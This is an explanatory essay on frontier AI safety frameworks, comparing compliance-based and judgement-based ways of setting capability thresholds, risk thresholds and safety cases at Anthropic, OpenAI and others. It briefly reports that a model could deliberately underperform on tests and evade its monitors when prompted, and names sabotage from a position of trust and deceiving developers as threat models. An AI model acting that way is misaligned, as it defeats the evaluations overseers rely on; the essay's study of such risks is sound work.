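# Compliance and judgement in managing catastrophic risk from frontier AI

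## Safety frameworks and the two approaches to risk

A safety framework is a written policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies apply to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in use. Under each policy, the company promises to follow certain procedures but still has to judge, case by case, what its evidence shows. Much of the argument about frameworks is over how much to decide by procedure and how much by judgement.

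Catastrophic risk has no single definition, but it roughly means the risk of mass death, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which they concede is somewhat arbitrary. Developers usually say they aim to keep such risk at an "acceptable" level but, as Alaga and colleagues point out, each developer decides for itself what is acceptable.

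### What a framework contains

Most frameworks start from threat models, which are detailed accounts of how a model could lead to a catastrophe, including who would use it and the steps involved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, traces the method to cybersecurity and national security in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common threats were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up everything else. Some companies also cover models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their own developers. Meta's framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks,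 while the framework from Cohere, which sells to businesses, includes discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

For each threat, the developer then describes a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers specified duties. Developers describe these thresholds differently even for the same threat, so a model could in principle cross one company's threshold but not another's. In the versions METR compared at the end of 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asked whether help to actors with low or medium resources would add to expected harm "at severe scale".

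Companies use evaluations to test how close a model is to a threshold. Seven of the twelve companies state that they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, so as not to underestimate them. When a model reaches a threshold, the company's duties are mostly to apply safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without its protections. Others, such as usage monitoring and training the model to refuse harmful requests, limit what users can do with it. All twelve frameworks provide for safeguards at deployment, and eleven for weight security. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The last part of a framework is governance, which covers who decides, who oversees the decision, and how the company may change the document. METR found some provision for accountability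 and for updates in all twelve.

### From a proposal to twelve frameworks

Anthropic credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. Anthropic was the first major company to adopt it, publishing its policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level rested on an if-then commitment, a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps its most notable promise was to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures.

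A week later METR explained the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy, in its view, needs five components:

- limits: which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue
- protections: which measures are necessary to contain the risk
- evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs
- response: whether the developer is prepared to pause
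- accountability: how others can verify that the developer keeps its word

METR considered the case of a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. The developer would have to prevent users from getting this help and anyone from stealing the weights. If it could not keep users from getting the help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security improved.

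METR expected the scheme to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only where tests found danger. This argument depends on reliable tests, and METR acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

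OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The practice then spread through the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how they had chosen them. They would not develop or deploy a model if no measures could keep its risks below the thresholds. They would also assign responsibility and resources for this work, and report publicly on it except where disclosure would increase risk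 or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments were voluntary, and a company could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two came from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and the chipmaker Nvidia. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories that had not published a framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

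The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. California and the European Union have also attached legal duties to frameworks that began as voluntary promises.

### One model, two approaches

A compliance-based approach to risk sets duties in advance and checks conduct against them. Under a judgement-based approach, someone decides case by case what the evidence implies about risk and answers for the quality of the reasoning. The contrast is familiar from bank supervision. Sam Woods, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, argued that a "compliance, tick-box approach" would cause his supervisors to miss the larger picture (Woods, 2025). Andrew Likierman of the London Business School, whom Woods was interviewing,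 described judgement as a process in which people use their personal qualities, knowledge and experience to make a decision. Because it is a process, he said, they can improve it and explain it to others.

A hypothetical developer's framework sets a threshold for biological weapons, which a model reaches if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make one. The developer tests for this with a set of laboratory problems, and under the framework, a score of 60% counts as reaching the threshold. A new model scores 58%.

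Because the score is below the threshold, a compliance-based approach does not require the stronger safeguards, and the company may release the model with its ordinary protections. A reviewer would confirm that staff ran the right test on the right version of the model before release and recorded the result accurately. One advantage is that the company chose the threshold before it knew the score, so a manager with a launch date to meet cannot argue for raising it. Another is that an outsider can detect a breach without knowing any biology. However, the company would have had the same duties after a score of 20%. A drafter could add a safety margin, such as further tests for any model that scores above 50%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, favour safety margins because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly. But a margin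 is another threshold, and a model that scored 49% would avoid the further tests just as one that scored 20% would.

Under a judgement-based approach, the 58% score is one piece of evidence among several. The people responsible would want to know whether the testers had drawn out the model's full capability, how much the score varied between runs, what biologists noticed when they watched novices use the model, and whether existing filters would block the worst requests. They might delay the release, restrict it to vetted users or go ahead as planned, and they would have to write down why. They could also be more lenient than the rule. If the score were 62%, they might conclude that the test rewards textbook knowledge and that the model fails at the practical steps where novices get stuck.

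This freedom is also the main worry about the approach. A company under commercial pressure can usually find reasons for a launch it already wants. A reviewer who suspects the company has done this cannot point to a broken rule, and needs to know enough biology to show where the reasoning goes wrong.

### When the duty is set, and what the reviewer checks

The two approaches differ on two questions that discussions of safety frameworks often conflate. The first is whether the company (or a regulator) fixes the content of a duty beforehand or someone decides it when a case arises. The second is whether a reviewer checks that conduct conformed to the duty or that the reasoning was sound.

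Lawyers know the question of timing as the choice between rules and standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses the speed limit as its example of a rule. A driver who exceeds 65 miles per hour has broken the law, whatever the other circumstances. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because someone still has to work out what reasonable care required in the circumstances. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for whoever judges the act later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

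By this reasoning, rules are poorly suited to frontier AI. Writing a good rule is worth the effort when similar cases recur, but a developer may release only a few frontier models before their abilities make the rule outdated. Kaplow also distinguished when a requirement's content is decided from how detailed it is, since a rule can be simple or complex. A framework's length is therefore a poor guide to how much it fixes in advance.

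Alaga and colleagues grade a framework's effectiveness (whether it would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it) separately from adherence (whether the company will follow it). A company could follow its framework perfectly and still have set the wrong thresholds.

Since the answers can vary independently, there are four combinations.

| | Reviewer checks conformity | Reviewer checks reasoning |
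|---|---|---|
| **Duty fixed beforehand** | A framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release. The reviewer compares the date of the test with the date of release. | The Seoul signatories promised to explain how they chose their thresholds. The reviewer asks whether a company's explanation is convincing. |
| **Duty settled at the time** | A safety committee decides that only vetted users may have a particular model. The reviewer checks that the company restricted access. | A safety committee weighs all the evidence on a model and approves its release. The reviewer asks whether the evidence supports that decision. |

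The pure compliance-based approach is at the top left and the pure judgement-based approach is at the bottom right. A duty can move between cells without anyone rewriting it. For example, a company's duty to reason about its thresholds becomes a duty to file a document if a reviewer only confirms that the company has published an explanation, without assessing its quality.

### Why every framework is a mixture

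No published framework follows only one of the two approaches, and neither did METR's original proposal. METR proposed limits set in advance but also suggested an escape clause. If a developer thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, the developer might in some scenarios continue past its own limits, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

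OpenAI's framework bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but whether they do is a matter of judgement. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while understanding of the risks was still developing. xAI and Magic also leave room for judgement, even though METR reports that they rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most companies. xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", and Magic calls its capability levels illustrative. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, but these companies still commit to safeguards at deployment that a reviewer could look for.

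Stelling and her co-authors, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most significant actions, including a pause in development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and her colleagues checked whether the text contained commitments, and they acknowledge that documents may not reflect what companies do. The low scores are therefore good evidence that developers have fixed little in advance, but weak evidence about the quality of their judgement. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54%, which suggests that developers could fix a good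 deal more in advance.

Checking compliance with loosely worded commitments also takes judgement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades a company directly against its commitments may find compliance hard to measure and highly open to interpretation. One remedy is to translate each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can verify, but someone has to decide which controls capture the commitment's meaning.

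Mature regulatory regimes can also combine fixed rules with judgement. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) calls reliance on judgement a core principle, but it also holds banks at all times to minimum requirements, known as Threshold Conditions, and to a binding rulebook. Beyond these requirements, its supervisors form their own view of a bank's risks, and in *Our approach to advancing our objectives* (2023) the Authority accepts that this view will sometimes differ from the bank's. The bank doesn't write the rulebook or have the final say on the supervisor's judgement, whereas under a voluntary safety framework the developer both writes the fixed duties and makes the judgements.

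## Capability thresholds: how a test result becomes a duty

An if-then commitment leaves something to judgement at every step, even though it reads like a fixed duty. A developer has to describe a threat, set a threshold, choose something measurable to stand in for it, run tests, decide whether the results trigger the duty, apply the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from May 2025 until the company replaced it in February 2026, covers all seven steps.

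### From a threat to a threshold

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most damaging ways a model could cause harm. It also had to make a "compelling case" that it had not overlooked another threat that carried substantial risk. The policy required this work, but people could disagree about whether the list of threats was complete. Anthropic's original 2023 policy covered only devastation that a model caused directly. Kasirzadeh objected in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) that this leaves out disasters to which AI contributes indirectly. It also leaves out disasters that several models cause together, even though each model is below its own threshold.

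The developer then describes what a dangerous model could do. Wording such as "significantly help" doesn't specify how much help is significant. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports a common complaint that such wording is too vague to act as a trigger, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had met it. The British government had proposed a stricter standard, under which several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached a threshold. Sometimes a developer decides not to set a threshold. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed the ability to carry out cyberattacks as one to keep under review, partly because the same skills might be so useful to defenders that stronger safeguards would be unnecessary.

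A threshold that refers to "help" also needs a baseline to compare the model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two options. A developer can fix the baseline at a past date, as Anthropic did when it used 2023 as the baseline for assessing models before applying safeguards. This keeps the standard steady but could hold back a careful company while its rivals go ahead. Or the developer can count only what its model adds to the tools people already have, as Meta and Microsoft do. The Forum worries that this option allows "risk creep". If a company lets each new model raise a novice's chance of success by up to one percentage point, ten releases could raise it by almost ten points without any of them crossing the threshold.

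### What the test stands in for

Nobody can give novices a model and see whether they build a biological weapon, so developers measure proxies. For Claude Opus 4, the tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included probing by experts, long virology tasks, knowledge questions, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials of how much the model helped people with the acquisition of biological weapons.

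Kasirzadeh treats a safety framework as a measurement model, a method for estimating something that can't be observed (catastrophic risk) from things that can (test results). Social scientists judge such methods by their validity, meaning whether they measure the right thing, and their reliability, meaning whether they give consistent results. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. A multiple-choice virology exam gives nearly the same score every time, but may be a poor measure of whether a novice could get through the laboratory work. Having a panel of biologists watch novices at work tests that ability more directly, but two panels might reach different conclusions.

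Some proxy tests can rule out a capability but can't show that a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic considered this ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails at those tasks almost certainly can't replace a researcher, but one that succeeds may still be far from doing so. The proxy is easy to run and useful while models are weak, but once a model passes, the developer needs a harder test. Anthropic committed to start testing for the full threshold at that point.

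Pistillo proposes that standards bodies draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities that make up a dangerous one, for all companies to use. This would make companies easier to compare and stop them from so easily choosing tests that suit them. Someone would still have to show that the listed abilities predict harm, which is harder.

### How hard to try and how sure to be

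A test result also depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to run its full tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements in techniques such as prompting. The testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or get round the refusals. They also had to do at least some basic fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task. Finally, they had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with expert prompting and additional software, and decide for themselves what counted as realistic.

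The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even allowing for improvements that a moderately well-funded group could make after release. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had reached it. This default was the most important rule in the procedure because it settled what would happen when the evidence was unclear. But the people in charge still had to decide when the evidence was clear enough, and the allowance for later improvements relied on informal forecasts of effects that Anthropic conceded were very difficult to estimate.

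The policy listed what the safeguards had to achieve once the duty applied. For deployment, Anthropic had to show, among other things, that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help. The policy deliberately did not specify how many hours of attempted attacks this would take or what would count as a pass. For security, Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees working on security or in related roles. If it could not meet the standard immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, if the failure was in security, delete the weights.

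Before release, Anthropic also had to confirm that the model was far enough below the next threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, made the final decision.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on a set of laboratory tasks as reaching its threshold for biological weapons. Its new model solves 42% of the tasks. The testers think better prompting would add 5 to 15 points, so a determined user might get the model to solve 47% to 57%. Whether the duty applies depends on the decision rule.

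| Decision rule | Figure to compare with 50% | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the measured score | 42% | No |
| Add a safety margin of 5 points | 47% | No |
| Add a safety margin of 10 points | 52% | Yes |
| Require confidence that the model reaches the threshold (lowest estimate) | 47% | No |
| Use the middle estimate | 52% | Yes |
| Require the developer to rule the threshold out (highest estimate) | 57% | Yes |

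A framework could instead set a limit on the acceptable chance that a model crosses the threshold, and apply the duty when the chance exceeds that limit. Better prompting would have to add at least 8 points for this model to reach 50%. If every gain between 5 and 15 points is equally likely, the chance of this is 70%. The duty would therefore apply to this model if the limit were 10%, but not if it were 90%.

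The number of tasks matters as well. With 100 tasks, sampling error alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 52%, so the testers could not confidently rule out 50% even without better prompting. With 400 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 37% to 47%.

Even the strictest rule in the table depends on judgement, because someone had to estimate the gain from better prompting. If the testers had estimated it at 2 to 7 points, the highest estimate would have been 49% and the rule would have allowed the release. They could spend another week on prompting and replace the estimate with a measurement, but they would then have to estimate what a further week might add.

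The rules also produce different mistakes. If developers have to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they will sometimes pay for safeguards that a harmless model did not need. If they rely on the measured score, they will sometimes release a model that users later make dangerous. When the risk is mass death, the second mistake is much worse, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, at least when it is able to put the safeguards in place.

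### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

Anthropic applied this standard of proof in May 2025. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started to prepare them anyway because it expected that models in the near future might need them. After the biological tests on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. It said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed them, and that it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

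The deployment protections were narrow. Separate AI classifiers monitored what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked help with extended work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are very large files, so these limits would slow a thief down and give the company more time to notice. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's deployment measures met the standard.

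In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The threats it covered had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and published it in its changelog. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but a reviewer who checked only whether it met the standard would have missed that the standard had become easier to meet.

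By February 2026, after more than nine months and much further work, including a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had not yet published the trial's results. The activation is therefore poor evidence that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. It was not clearly a false alarm either, because Anthropic had not been able to make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic had foreseen in version 2.2 that it might spend a long period unable either to show that a model was close to a threshold or to rule it out. It could take precautions in this case because the safeguards were achievable. When safeguards are not achievable, a company will be under pressure not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

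### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also could not at first rule out that a model had reached a threshold, but a firm finding followed within weeks. Its framework rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

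OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it monitored the model for risky actions during training and testing. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the threshold.

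The evidence shows how quickly a proxy can stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

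No formula connects these results to the threshold. The published examples come from browser software and an operating system, and someone at OpenAI had to decide that they were good enough evidence about "many" critical systems. That decision seems reasonable and cautious, but another company could have read the same words and asked for more examples first.

OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It reported that when testers tried to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not say what rate would have been too low. Classifiers and monitoring provided further protection. The company released Astra on 3 September and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's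 warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, while Anthropic still had no firm finding after nine months. Much of the difference probably comes from what each company could test. Researchers can safely produce a working attack on a real browser in a laboratory, which is direct proof of the ability, but they have no equivalent test for biological weapons.

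A poor result from Astra would have been harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done so unprompted. Still, developers can rely on a low score only if they have reason to believe the model performed as well as it could.

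### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold limits risk directly, in terms of how likely and how severe a harm would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this, and operators whose risk falls between the two must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly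 disproportionate to the benefit.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people counts the same as one certain death. Regulators who consider the first worse can set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, and most risk thresholds for deaths are set this way.

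Aviation and nuclear engineers can use such numbers because they have records of how often components fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the aviation limit. The Frontier Model Forum points out that estimates for frontier AI rest largely on expert opinion, since there is no comparable history. AI models also have far more uses than a reactor, and much of the concern is about deliberate misuse, which component failure rates don't measure.

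To calculate the risk from an AI model, a developer might assume that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon that would kill 10,000 people, and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model and a 0.1% chance with it. The model would then add 10 × 0.0009 × 10,000 = 90 expected deaths a year. If the limit were 100, the developer could release the model. But an expert who put the chance of success with the model at 1% would calculate 990 expected deaths, and there are too few past attacks to show which estimate is better.

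Koessler and colleagues nevertheless see several advantages in risk thresholds. Because these thresholds concern the harm itself, a developer is less likely to restrict abilities that turn out to be harmless. A company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and direct its safety spending accordingly. As with a capability threshold, setting the limit in advance makes it harder to move later. The company also remains free to choose whichever safeguards work best.

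The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable to use this way. A company that has fixed its limit can still skew its estimate to stay under it, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the number would make the result look more credible than it is. Someone also has to decide how much risk the benefits of AI justify. Other industries offer little guidance, since their limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Kasirzadeh raises a similar problem with the death tolls and damage figures that companies use to define a catastrophe. If those figures lack a clear justification, a company could argue for higher ones to place its model at a lower risk level.

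For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. In the example above, the limit of 100 expected deaths corresponds to a 0.11% chance of success for each group. The developer would set its capability threshold at a model that raises the chance to that level, then look for tests that could detect such a model. The threshold would be no more certain than the estimates behind it. Koessler and colleagues would also let risk estimates inform release decisions directly, for instance by requiring the company to notify its board or run further tests when an estimate exceeds the limit. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, though a regulator would then have to examine the reasoning behind companies' estimates case by case.

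## Written arguments that a model is safe enough

A safety framework can list the safeguards that a dangerous model needs, or it can require the developer to argue that the risk is acceptably low. Engineers in other hazardous industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for a model that only vetted researchers can use would therefore not cover a release to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. This definition does not specify how much risk is unacceptable.

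A developer required to install every safeguard on a fixed list has complied once it installs them, even if users then find a jailbreak (a way round the model's protections) that defeats them all. If the developer must instead show that the risk is low, the jailbreak undermines its argument, and it has to improve the safeguards or give up the conclusion. It can also choose the safeguards that suit the model, but someone then has to judge whether its argument is good.

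### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a main claim, which the author breaks down into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. The author also gives arguments for why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these together support the main one.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's main claim is that the release will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause mass death with such a weapon. These people could get the model's help by using the product or by stealing the weights, so the developer needs claims about both.

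| Claim | Evidence | Argument | A critic's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters block dangerous requests | Skilled testers made 1,000 attempts to get round the filters, and all failed | Novices are less skilled than the testers | What if thousands of people try and share what they learn? |
| Staff find and fix new jailbreaks in time | In drills, staff fixed every planted jailbreak within two days | Making a weapon takes months of repeated help | Are real jailbreaks harder to spot than planted ones? |
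| Small teams cannot steal the weights | Hired hackers failed to copy them in a month | Small teams have fewer resources than the hackers | Did the hackers try to bribe an employee? |
| All traffic passes through the filters | Engineers checked the logs of every product | A novice has no unfiltered way to reach the model | Did they check the tools that contractors use? |

Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent. If the main claim needed all four, the developer could be only 81% sure that the argument holds (0.95⁴). But the filters and the repair of jailbreaks back each other up. If either is enough to stop a novice, the figure rises to 90%. If the same trick would defeat both, the repairs add nothing and the figure is 86%. A checklist would not show which of these three cases applies.

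Even the claim that all traffic passes through the filters needs evidence, because Anthropic got it wrong. *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, San Juan 8's press account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, reports that some traffic bypassed the biological classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. The traffic came from outside contractors who collected human ratings of Anthropic's models, and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic rechecked the material and found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations. After reviewing the relevant ones by hand, it found no clear case in which someone had gained significant help towards a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk, because a protection it had believed to be active had been off for months.

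### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic moved in stages from lists of tests and controls to written arguments. In October 2024, it replaced the tests it had specified in advance with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In February 2026, it rewrote its policy as version 3.0 and made a similar change for safeguards. It now considered lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue.

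Version 2.2 opened with a public promise that Anthropic would not build or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 contains no such commitment. Anthropic also stopped specifying higher AI Safety Levels in advance. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that it had never clearly defined the next level. Security that could stop a government from stealing model weights became a recommendation for the industry.

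Anthropic's old policy required the company to write an affirmative case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed both the threshold and the requirement.

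Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, channels for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside check on its procedures. It also separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table summarises version 3.1, from April 2026.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What every developer should be able to argue |
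|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Even well-resourced groups will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe |
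| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust, such as inside an AI company | Describe the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, and test models for harmful tendencies | No user or insider will gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

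The table's middle column mostly lists actions, while the right-hand column lists conclusions that a developer should be able to defend with a "strong argument". The right-hand column only suggests measures that would probably support those conclusions. Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard for basic weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will.

Even with fewer fixed rules, the policy needs thresholds, and Anthropic has struggled to define the one for automated research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that progress itself had to double. If AI normally advanced by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate would produce the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in one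 year. In July 2026, Anthropic excluded from the threshold cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them but the overall rate is constant or slowing.

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic still said that its models had not reached this level. On 9 November, it concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day the company announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The paper points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. The finding that the company has met the threshold means that its own plan for automated research applies. By itself, the finding does not oblige Anthropic to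 make the matching argument in the right-hand column, or to stop until it can.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes its main arguments in Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months. Each covers all the models it has released, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, from July 2026, a report must describe the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include:

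- the threats that the company considered and how it chose them
- evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains from each threat, and the overall level of risk
- whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why
- plans for further monitoring and risk reduction
- a review of past decisions, including changes to safeguards and missed goals

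A company has to use the evidence to decide whether the benefits justify the risks, which Anthropic calls the risk-benefit determination. This might mean weighing faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, and the policy does not set out a method for doing so. Two people could agree on every fact in the report and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

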